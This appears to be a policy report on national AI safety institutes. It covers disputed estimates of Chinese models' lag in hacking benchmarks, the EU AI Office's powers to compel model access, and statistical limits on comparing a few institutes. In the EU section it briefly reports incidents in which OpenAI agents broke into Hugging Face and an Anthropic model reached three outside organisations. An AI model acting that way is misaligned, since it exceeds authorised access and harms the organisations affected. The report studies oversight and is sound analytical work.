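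The American formula also doesn't account for lucky guesses or for tasks that separate strong models from weak ones unusually well. Some versions of item response theory do, including the one in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). The US institute chose the most basic version because it is simple and predicts results well. That is reasonable, but no version with a single ability score per model can represent a model that is nearly level with the leaders in mathematics and far behind in hacking. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) makes the general point that treating the gap as one distance obscures which capabilities the open models have.

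The institutes also give different impressions of the trend. Brand and Lambert read the American chart as showing a widening gap, while the UK institute reported that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025. The British comparison is hard to check because the 2025 figures come from internal tests. V4 Pro's result in the long attack would also push the new range above 7 months. The gap could also have narrowed in hacking while widening overall.

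### Kimi K3: the institutes pool their tests

The institutes avoided this kind of disagreement in their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they published in July 2026 despite the American halt on reports about leading models. Their two main tests were The Last Ones, from the British collection, and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that the Americans had just used on GLM-5.2. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks.

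| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Both tests put Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the best American models. The agreement is useful because one test requires a deep understanding of a single program and the other requires a long sequence of actions. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert the results into a lag in months. They also warned that Kimi K3's overall hacking score was less certain than other models' scores because it came from ExploitBench alone.

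The same data could be used to make Kimi K3's lag look short, because it completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs about three months after the Mythos preview did. But by then the two best American models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. A single success also depends on luck. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time, which would make its lag look longer. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure.

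Pooling did not remove every discrepancy. The US institute's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% in the joint assessment, and neither document explains the difference. A joint report also cannot show whether the two institutes would have reached the same result separately.

### Does the US institute want a wide gap?

The US institute's mandate gives it an interest in finding that Chinese models are far behind. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore needs to be especially careful with benchmarks that outsiders can't run.

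Its main defence is that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. This rules out the crudest kind of bias, in which testers run twenty benchmarks and publish the nine that suit them, but it could still have chosen subjects in which American models were already known to be strong. A dated public plan would make the commitment easier to verify.

There is also a good reason for the secrecy, because developers can train their models on public benchmarks, by accident or on purpose, which inflates the scores. Only one of the three disputed benchmarks, PortBench, is a private government test. The puzzles belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, and the US institute describes its hacking challenges as public.

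*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by researchers outside government, found a similar pattern. It put open models 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. This suggests that a preference for private tests could produce the American figure without national bias. The 8–10 month estimate may be somewhat too high, because outside hosting services sometimes run open models badly and OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks. The US institute avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on its own cloud servers.

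DeepSeek had an interest in choosing favourable benchmarks too. According to the US institute, the company's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. But DeepSeek claimed less than this suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that the company conceded a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" in its technical paper and named Opus 4.5 as one of the models V4 Pro resembled. The UK institute later picked the same model.

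Bias does not easily explain some American findings, because officials trying to exaggerate the American lead would have had little reason to publish them. In May 2026 the US institute reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. It also put GLM-5.2's lag in hacking at four months, which was no longer than the British estimate.

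The UK institute also has a stake in the result. It presents the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before powerful hacking tools become available without safeguards, so a shorter lag makes its warning more urgent. Politicians can choose the estimate that suits their argument. Khanna wrote in his August letter that Chinese models were potentially only 3–6 months behind.

The two institutes can still check directly why they disagree. DeepSeek upgraded V4 Pro in August, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026), but the April version that both institutes tested was downloadable, so they can run it again. The UK institute could run PortBench on it, and the US institute could run the 70 British tasks. If each test showed the same lag as before even though the other institute ran it, the choice of tasks would explain the disagreement. If each institute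 found the same lag as before even though it used the other's test, the cause would be in how each institute works.

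## The EU AI Office and the effect of legal powers

The American and British institutes could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without permission because it is downloadable, but they need the company's consent to test closed models. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access since 2 August 2026, and a company that refuses risks a fine. Such powers are not necessary for early access, since the UK institute tested leading models such as Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, apparently before any EU body did. It is still unclear whether an evaluator with legal powers achieves more than one that relies on goodwill, as many people expect, because the EU has so far used only its power to demand information.

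### What the Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises *providers*, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyber-attacks or loss of human control. The main supervisory powers are in Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the AI Act.

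- *Demanding information.* The Commission can require the documents that the Act obliges providers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying.
- *Evaluating models.* The AI Office can test a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access for this purpose and appoint outside experts to do the testing.
- *Requiring measures.* The Commission can tell a provider to meet certain duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

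The Act calls each of these a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the European Commission's access to a model can include its weights (the numbers learned in training), the computers that run it, and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

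### How the Commission has used its powers

The powers began on the planned date, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed. The EU had amended the Act in July through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows many changes, but the Commission's online edition of the Act, which labels them, shows none in Articles 91 to 93. The detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

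The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, put the number of recipients at more than thirty.

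The Office then asked about the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission sought more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

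Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not announced any compulsory evaluation, required measure or fine under the new powers, though in September a spokesman mentioned recalling models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

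### Does a regulator belong in the comparison?

In 1970 the political scientist Giovanni Sartori warned against *conceptual stretching*, which means making a concept cover more cases by making it vaguer. He later described an imaginary researcher who studies "cat-dogs" and wants to know whether they all bark. Some do and some don't, and more data won't help, because cats and dogs should not have been put in one category.

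Sartori argued that the more features a definition requires, the fewer cases it fits. A researcher who wants to include more cases has to drop a required feature openly and accept a more general concept. This report defines an institute as a government body that tests advanced AI models. Dropping the testing requirement would leave something like "a public body responsible for AI safety". The AI Office clearly fits that definition, but so do many ministries and regulators that never test a model.

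The original definition would have to be much broader to include the Office, as its staffing shows. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Office also enforces rules on copyright, on labelling AI-generated content, and on some prohibited uses of AI. Counting published model tests would be a poor way to compare the Office with the UK institute, because testing is a smaller part of the Office's work.

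The alternative is to compare a single function that both bodies share, such as model evaluation. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that the AI Office and the UK institute have overlapping mandates and share several functions. Comparing model evaluation means setting the Office's 38 safety staff against the UK institute's 100 or so technical staff and leaving out the people who work on copyright.

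Comparison by function has its own difficulties. Companies take the safety team's requests seriously because the same organisation can fine them, so an analyst who looks only at the team may leave out the cause under study. Evaluation may also work differently inside a regulator. A British tester needs a finding that convinces the company's engineers, while a European one may need a finding that survives a legal challenge, which takes longer to produce. The EU body known to be testing the leading hacking models is its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office. A comparison by function therefore has to include ENISA, even though the Commission holds the powers under the AI Act.

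### What the claim predicts

"Achieves more" is too vague to test, so the table divides it into four predictions. The evidence column covers the period up to early December 2026.

| Subject | If legal powers help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The EU gets models that companies would rather withhold, and sees more of them | ENISA is testing two leading models, apparently by agreement |
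| Speed | The EU's wait for a new model shrinks compared with Britain's | Shorter for GPT-6 Astra than for Mythos, but still behind Britain |
| Repairs | Companies make expensive changes that they would refuse a voluntary tester | None known |
| Candour | Companies reveal facts that they would otherwise have kept back | Formal requests followed inadequate voluntary documents; the replies are not public |

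Legal powers could probably make the most difference to repairs, because the voluntary repairs of 2025 are little evidence of what companies do when a repair is expensive or would delay a launch.

### Access with and without powers

The best evidence that legal powers are unnecessary comes from Anthropic's Mythos. The UK institute had already tested the model when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked with Anthropic but had no direct access, and the Commission did not answer when asked whether the AI Office had access.

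| Model | UK institute | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Tested by April | No confirmed access in April |
| Mythos 5 | Tested | ENISA testing in September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No test before release | No ENISA access in September |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Tested before release | ENISA access about a week after release |

The April comparison can't show whether legal powers are useful, because the Commission couldn't compel anyone then either. Britain must have had some other advantage, such as its testers' reputation or the relationships they had built since 2023.

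ENISA's access seems to owe less to the new law than its timing suggests. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* calls the access one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was designed to create. But Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA access by 1 June, two months before the powers began, as part of a programme for selected organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI was already offering the Commission access to a different model in May.

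An American export ban also delayed the Mythos offer. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Members of the European Parliament had been pressing for access since May, which might also have helped. The Commission has not explained what led to the agreement.

However, the law may still have influenced the early offers, because companies had known for two years that the powers were coming. Virkkunen reminded Parliament that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A company that expects to have to hand over a model in August may prefer to offer it in June and look cooperative. Because of this effect, which researchers call anticipation, the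 months before August are not a reliable guide to what happens without legal powers.

Legal powers might still make access more secure. When the US government asked companies in September to withhold new models from the UK, no law prevented them from complying. A company asked to withhold a model from a European evaluation would have to weigh the request against a possible fine, and could cite that fine when arguing against the request with US officials.

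That protection has limits. The Act covers models that a company puts on the EU market, and Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not tell journalists which versions are available in the EU. A company could also keep a model out of Europe. And if the American government issued a binding export order instead of a request, the company would face two conflicting laws.

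The Act also exempts research, and lawyers told Euronews that it therefore does not cover a company's testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans disagreed, telling Bloomberg that the summer's accidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Some duties do begin early, and *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But if the lawyers are right, European powers are weakest before release, when the UK institute does much of its most useful work.

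### Other explanations for a difference

If the EU gets better access than Britain by 2028, the size of its market could be the reason. The EU has about 450 million people, more than six times as many as Britain, and a company might cooperate to protect its sales there even without the Act. Market size also makes the Act's powers a stronger threat, because exclusion from the EU would cost a company far more than exclusion from a small country. A small country that copied the Act might therefore get much less from it.

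If the EU does worse instead, an obvious possible explanation is its smaller staff. The AI Office has well under half as many people working on AI safety as the UK institute has technical staff. (In June, Virkkunen put the Office's figure at over 40, slightly higher than the one given to Soares.) The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole Office so that it can use its new powers. If legal powers bring extra staff, and the extra staff improve evaluations, then adjusting for staffing when comparing the two institutions would hide some of the powers' effect.

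The AI Act is also only one of the laws that companies must follow in Europe. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok chatbot under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If X improved Grok's safeguards next year, the AI Act might have contributed little to the change.

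American political pressure could deter the Commission from using its powers. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". If the AI Office avoided using its powers for fear of tariffs, we would learn little about what such powers can achieve. Its restraint would still matter to a government deciding whether to copy the Act, because that government's own regulator might come under the same pressure.

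The lack of results so far is very weak evidence against the claim, because a slow start is about equally likely whether or not the powers eventually work. By early December the Commission had held them for only four months. One of the two grounds for an evaluation applies only if the Commission finds that the information it already has is insufficient. It must also send a company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can impose a fine.

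### Does the threat of fines make companies share less?

Those who favour voluntary testing worry that a company will be less frank with a body that can punish it. Exchanges such as OpenAI's weekly meetings with British testers in 2025 could be at risk. In an enforcement case, lawyers would probably check every sentence before the company sent it, because an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. Under Article 91, the lawyers can also reply on the company's behalf.

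Third parties may have the same worry. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a formal case agrees that the accused company may get access to them. Business secrets have some protection, mainly because only certain outside lawyers and experts may see unredacted versions. Even so, a small testing firm that depends on OpenAI for contracts might hesitate to volunteer what it knows.

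Aviation offers some support for this view. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator has agreed not to use most of those reports against them. The scheme's designers thought pilots would otherwise stay silent. But the regulator still has its powers, so the example is better evidence for separating testers from enforcers than for having no enforcers.

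One argument for compulsion is that a voluntary arrangement covers only the companies that volunteer, and lets them leave out whatever they like. Meta has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but the Commission can still demand information from it. Compulsion may even make it less risky for a company to admit a fault, because its competitors have to answer the same questions.

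How much a fine encourages candour depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, so that the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, and admitting a fault would cost it €200 million in delayed sales. These numbers are illustrative. If money is all it cares about, the company will admit the fault only if

chance of being caught × €1.5 billion > €200 million

which means a chance above about 13%. At 5%, hiding the fault is the better bet, even with the highest possible fine.

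The Commission therefore needs ways to check what companies tell it. In November, several research and campaign groups pointed out in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which should raise the chance of discovery somewhat. It can also consult the 60 independent experts on the scientific panel (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*), who held a special meeting in October on loss-of-control incidents.

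The evidence so far is consistent with both views. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after the summer's accidents, so the prospect of enforcement had not stopped them from cooperating. But the Office considered the documents inadequate, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies would have been franker with a body that couldn't fine them. The Commission hopes to avoid choosing between cooperation and enforcement by keeping informal talks as its "first tool of choice" and using its powers when talks are not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, described supervision before August as very cooperative. If companies now start sending lawyers to meetings in place of engineers, that would support the critics.

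### What to look for by 2028

The most persuasive evidence for the claim would be a company refusing to provide a model, then handing it over after a formal demand. This evidence would be stronger still if the US government had asked the company to withhold the model and British testers were still waiting for it. On repairs, the best evidence would be a company rejecting a costly change in informal talks, then making it once the Commission required it. On candour, it would be a formal reply that revealed a serious incident the company had not disclosed to anyone else.

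The claim would be weaker if the Commission demanded access several times and still received models later than the UK institute, or in a more restricted form. It would also be weaker if companies kept their best models out of Europe, or stopped sharing drafts and early test results with the AI Office while still sharing them with the UK institute. Any of these outcomes would be stronger evidence if the Office had by then hired enough technical staff to rule out a staff shortage, the simplest alternative explanation.

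Large fines would show only that the Commission was willing to use its powers. A lack of fines would be ambiguous too, since companies may comply because they expect punishment or ignore the rules because they don't. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need the dates on which the Commission first asked for each model informally, mentioned its powers, made a formal demand and received access, along with the dates on which the UK institute got the same model. The AI Office could start recording these dates now and publish them after a delay, without revealing anything about the models.

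## All the institutes at once: what so few cases can show

The EU is the only member of the Network whose evaluators can compel a company to hand over a model. Even if they were the best of the ten members, this alone would be weak evidence that legal powers help, because a feature that only one member has would belong to the top institute one time in ten even if it had no effect. Comparing all ten members can refute simple explanations of success, but it can't separate the effects of money, law, location and timing. The ten also aren't fully independent cases, since several governments copied Britain. Following one institute closely as its circumstances change avoids some of these problems, and Japan's is a good candidate because it is expanding quickly.

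### The seven other members

The table covers the members other than the UK, the US and the EU. A dash marks a figure not found.

| Member | Body and main work | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Secretariat in a government technology agency; writes guides and coordinates 12 ministries and agencies | ¥380m, then ¥8.8bn, in successive supplementary budgets | 31, some with other jobs |
| South Korea | Part of a state research institute, ETRI; policy research and testing | – | 6 technical evaluators |
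| Canada | Office in the industry department; pays for research and joins joint tests | C$50m over five years; C$50m more pledged in 2026 | – |
| Australia | Branch of the industry department; monitoring, testing and advice | A$29.8m over four years | – |
| Singapore | University research centre; research and testing tools | S$50m for the host centre in 2022 | – |
| France | INESIA, an alliance of existing public bodies | – | – |
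| Kenya | No working institute known | – | – |

The Japanese figures are from the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan to strengthen the institute. The institute's own slides (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) describe three roles: supporting the government, acting as a national hub for AI safety, and building international consensus.

Canada's institute mostly works through other organizations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) lists ten small research grants and two larger projects run through CIFAR, a research funding body, and 13 projects with the National Research Council on subjects such as detecting deepfakes. McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026) reported the second C$50 million. Because it equals the original sum, someone compiling the figures carelessly could easily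 count the two as one. According to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*, the second sum is for expanding the institute, which suggests that it is new money.

Australia's institute is the newest. Ministerial briefings in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describe four teams. One does hands-on testing, and the others track risks, advise agencies and keep in touch with regulators. The department expected to be able to test leading models itself by the end of April 2026.

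Staff counts are hard to compare even when they exist. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compares South Korea's 6 technical evaluators with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain. But according to Japan's Cabinet Office, Britain has about 200 staff in total, and 90 of them are specialists. The ratio of British to South Korean staff who can test a model is therefore closer to 15 to 1 than to 33 to 1.

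The ratio between two institutes' budgets depends on which years are compared. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, put the British budget at A$120 million a year. This is 16 times Australia's average annual budget over four years, but 34 times the A$3.5 million that Australia allotted for the first year.

India and China are outside the Network. India announced an institute in January 2025 that works through universities and other partners. The following month a group of Chinese organisations presented itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Leaving China out matters for some questions, such as whether companies that make advanced models help or hinder a national institute, because China is one of the few countries with such companies.

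### Many variables, few cases

The political scientist Arend Lijphart described the basic difficulty in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method* (1971) as having many variables and few cases. Suppose a researcher thinks five yes-or-no conditions might matter: a large budget, legal powers, a leading AI company at home, a newly created body, and an early start. The number of possible combinations is

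2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Five yes-or-no conditions give 32 possible combinations. Ten institutes can fill at most ten of them, so at least 22 stay empty, and more if any institutes share a combination. As a result, there will usually be no two institutes that differ only in their legal powers. A sixth condition would double the number of combinations to 64.

Lijphart suggested four remedies: find more cases, combine variables, choose cases that are alike in most respects, and use theory to pick the few most important variables to study. Finding more cases is hard when only about a dozen governments have an institute. Japan's Cabinet Office has in effect tried the second remedy by sorting foreign institutes into three types. Britain and the United States build testing ability inside government, the EU and France rely on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source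 tools and research communities. Three types are far more manageable than 32 combinations, but this sorting puts Britain and the United States together, although only one of them still publishes its tests.

Stanley Lieberson, a sociologist, raised a deeper objection in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991). In his example, two drunk drivers run a red light, and one hits a car coming from the right while the other meets no car. The two cases differ only in whether another car was there, so by Mill's method of difference the other car caused the accident and the alcohol didn't. The mistake is to assume that a cause always produces its effect. Drinking makes an accident more likely, in combination with other things, and that pattern would show among thousands of drivers but can't show in two.

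Similarly, the UK institute got early access to GPT-6 Astra but not to Mythos 5.1, although its budget, staff and legal position were the same for both models. At most, those features make access more likely. A table with one entry per institute would have to record Britain as either a success or a failure.

### What chance alone could produce

A permutation test shows how little ten cases can prove about a feature that few of them have. The researcher assumes that the feature makes no difference and works out every way it could have been distributed among the institutes. The *p-value* is the share of these arrangements that would look at least as favourable as the real one. It is one-sided if the researcher counts only results in the predicted direction, such as better performance with legal powers.

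If one institute of ten has the feature and it performs best, there are ten institutes the feature could have belonged to, and one of them is the best. The p-value is 1 in 10, or 0.1. No result could make it smaller, however far ahead the institute is, because the test uses only the order. Researchers conventionally want a value below 0.05. For a feature that five institutes have, the number of possible distributions is

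10! ÷ (5! × 5!) = 252

and only one of them puts all five in the top five places.

| Institutes with the feature | Possible distributions | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

Legal powers are in the first row for now, but they may move to the second. In November 2026, the Australian government announced a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models. Williams (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the existing institute would carry out the checks. If the law passes, and Australia and the EU later take the top two places, the p-value would be about 0.02.

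That calculation is valid only if the researcher picks the feature before seeing the ranking. Every institute has some feature that the other nine lack. Singapore's is in a university, Japan's answers to a dozen ministries and agencies, and the EU's has legal powers. Whichever institute ranks first, a commentator can then find its unique feature and credit it with the success, so a p-value of 0.1 for a feature chosen this way is no evidence that the feature mattered.

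A very small p-value would make luck an unlikely explanation, but it wouldn't show which other explanation is right. If the top five institutes were the only new, separate ones and also the only ones in rich countries, the test would give a p-value of 0.004 for both newness and wealth.

### A truth table for five members

The American sociologist Charles Ragin developed *qualitative comparative analysis* (QCA) for studies with too few cases for ordinary statistics. In *The Comparative Method* (1987), he treated each case as a combination of conditions and used Boolean algebra, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", to find which combinations lead to a result. The method suits causes that work only together, and it allows different combinations to lead to the same result.

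We know of no study that applies QCA to the institutes, so the table below and its codings are new. It covers the five members with a usable staff count. The result to explain is whether public evidence shows that the member tested a leading closed model before release. The conditions are:

- *Staff (S)*: at least 30 people work on testing or model safety.
- *Developer at home (D)*: a company that makes leading models has its headquarters there.
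- *Early start (E)*: the body was working as an AI safety institute by the end of February 2024.

| Member | Staff | Developer at home | Early start | Tested before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Yes | No | No | None known |
| Japan | No | No | Yes | None known |
| South Korea | No | No | No | None known |

Ragin's rule for reducing such a table is simple. If two combinations lead to the same result and differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference and can be dropped. The two successes, Britain and the United States, differ only in having a leading developer at home. With capital letters for conditions that are present, small letters for those that are absent, and a plus sign for "or", the reduction is

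S·D·E + S·d·E = S·E

An institute with enough staff and an early start gets to test models before release, wherever their developers are based. The EU has the staff and Japan had the early start, but neither gets this access, so one condition alone is not enough. This would be a useful finding for a country planning an institute, if it held up.

The doubtful entry is Japan's staff. Japan's Cabinet Office counts 31 people, including some who hold other posts, but the entry is "no" because the Cabinet Office concedes in the same document that the institute has been unable to build or run its own tests. The document also lists about 30 people for the American institute, in the same row as Japan's 31, so anyone coding by total staff would have to treat the two alike.

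With that one entry changed to yes, Japan and Britain have identical conditions and different results. Ragin calls this a contradiction, and advises researchers to go back to the cases and look for a condition they have missed. A researcher in a hurry might instead follow a common rule of thumb and count the combination as a failure, because it succeeded only half the time. The United States is then the only success left, and the formula is S·D·E. Three of the eight combinations still include a developer at home but have no real example. If the researcher also assumes that those three would have succeeded, the formula shrinks to

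D

Changing one entry has turned a leading developer at home from the condition that makes no difference into the only one that does.

Britain's entry for developers is doubtful too, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American. If Britain's entry for developers is yes and Japan keeps its original no for staff, the successes no longer differ in any condition. Both S·E and D then fit the table, given suitable assumptions about the empty combinations.

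### Criticisms of the method, and some replies

A standard complaint about QCA is that its conclusions can depend on a single entry. The political scientist Simon Hug showed in 2013 that small measurement errors can change them. Defenders reply that researchers should rerun the analysis under every plausible coding and keep only the conclusions that hold in all of them. Ragin also developed a version that replaces yes and no with degrees, so Japan's staff might score 0.4. This represents Japan more fairly, but researchers still have to choose the score.

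A worse problem with the original table is that any of the ten ways to distribute two successes among five members would have produced a perfectly fitting formula. Each member has its own combination of conditions, so no two could contradict each other. The chance that two randomly placed successes would land on exactly the two members with both staff and an early start is 1 in 10, the same weak figure as in the permutation test. Bear Braumoeller (2015) proposed adding permutation tests to QCA for this reason.

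In 2014, Samuel Lucas and Alisha Szatrowski tested QCA on simulated data whose causes they had set, and found that it often failed to recover them. Ragin answered that they had misunderstood and misapplied the method, which depends on knowing the cases well. His point has some force, because anyone who knew the Japanese institute would ask what the staff do before coding its staff. But if QCA is reliable only when the researcher already understands the cases, much of its reliability comes from that understanding.

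The table also combines evidence from different years. The American staff count of 34 is from 2026, but the best evidence that the institute tested models before release is from 2024. CSIS estimated that year that the established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. On that estimate, the American entry for staff might be "no", and the formula S·E would then fail for the United States. Researchers can build a separate table for each period, but they need good figures for each one.

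QCA works better for finding questions. Once Britain and Japan both count as having staff and an early start, their cases form a contradiction. This is more useful than any of the formulas because it leads researchers to ask what those staff were hired to do.

### Copies are not independent evidence

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented to the Anthropological Institute in London a study of marriage customs among more than 300 peoples. Certain customs tended to occur together, which he took as evidence that one led to the other. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the peoples had developed the customs independently. If twenty had inherited or borrowed a pair of customs from one source, they were closer to one observation than to twenty. Social scientists call this lack of independence between cases *Galton's problem*.

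The institutes are far from independent cases, because governments have helped and learned from one another in setting them up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that governments set up similar organisations in ten other countries, "often with UK assistance". The South Korean government sent people to study the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan before designing its own, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The Australian minister in charge, Tim Ayres, told senators that his department was making sure its institute was "set up much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes".

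Suppose most members have an institute that sits inside a government department and has no power over companies. If one government chose this design and the others followed, their agreement mostly reflects a single decision made in London in 2023, and is little evidence that each government weighed the options and found it the best.

Copying also weakens the permutation test, which assumes that each institute got its features independently. Suppose four of the ten institutes have a feature and fill the top four places. There are 210 ways to choose four institutes from ten, so the p-value is 1/210, or about 0.005. But if the ten are five pairs, and in each pair one country copied the other's whole design, then both institutes in a pair have the feature or neither does. There are only ten ways to choose two pairs from five, so the p-value rises to 0.1.

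Unlike interference, Galton's problem concerns where designs come from, so a researcher can reduce it by finding out who copied what. Imperfect copies are especially useful. Japan followed Britain within three months and copied the name and the lack of regulatory power, but not in-house testing, so a researcher can learn more about in-house testing from this pair than from two perfect copies.

### Why institutes might copy without improving

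In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike, a process they called *institutional isomorphism*. Organisations give in to pressure from those they depend on, imitate others when they are unsure what works, and hire people with the same training and professional ideas. All three can make organisations more alike and more respectable without making them better at their work.

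The idea that organisations copy others when they are uncertain fits AI testing well, since nobody can observe the attacks that a test prevented. In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to aim for a staff of 200, on a par with Britain. The ruling party had asked the government that same day to use the British institute as its benchmark. The target evidently comes from the British institute's size and not from a list of models to test. Matching Britain may also take more than 200 people, because the Cabinet Office's own table gives Britain's goal as 300. The detailed plan is more cautious and sets targets of 60 people in about a year and 100 in about three.

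The institutes also share professional habits. Members use the same testing toolkits and write joint guidance. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, reported that South Korea's director believed institutes around the world were shifting their focus from theoretical threats to malicious use. This shift might be isomorphism, or the institutes might all be responding sensibly to the same models. Finding members that adopted the new focus before they had any evidence of such misuse at home would suggest isomorphism.

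Copying the British design may be the best option for a country with six evaluators, which has too few people to experiment with institutional design. But DiMaggio and Powell's argument is a reason not to treat the design's popularity as proof of its quality.

Governments also tend to visit the institutes with the best reputations. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes explained how studying only successes can mislead. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan and South Korea, noticed that their governments repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes looked at many more developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and found little sign of the relationship.

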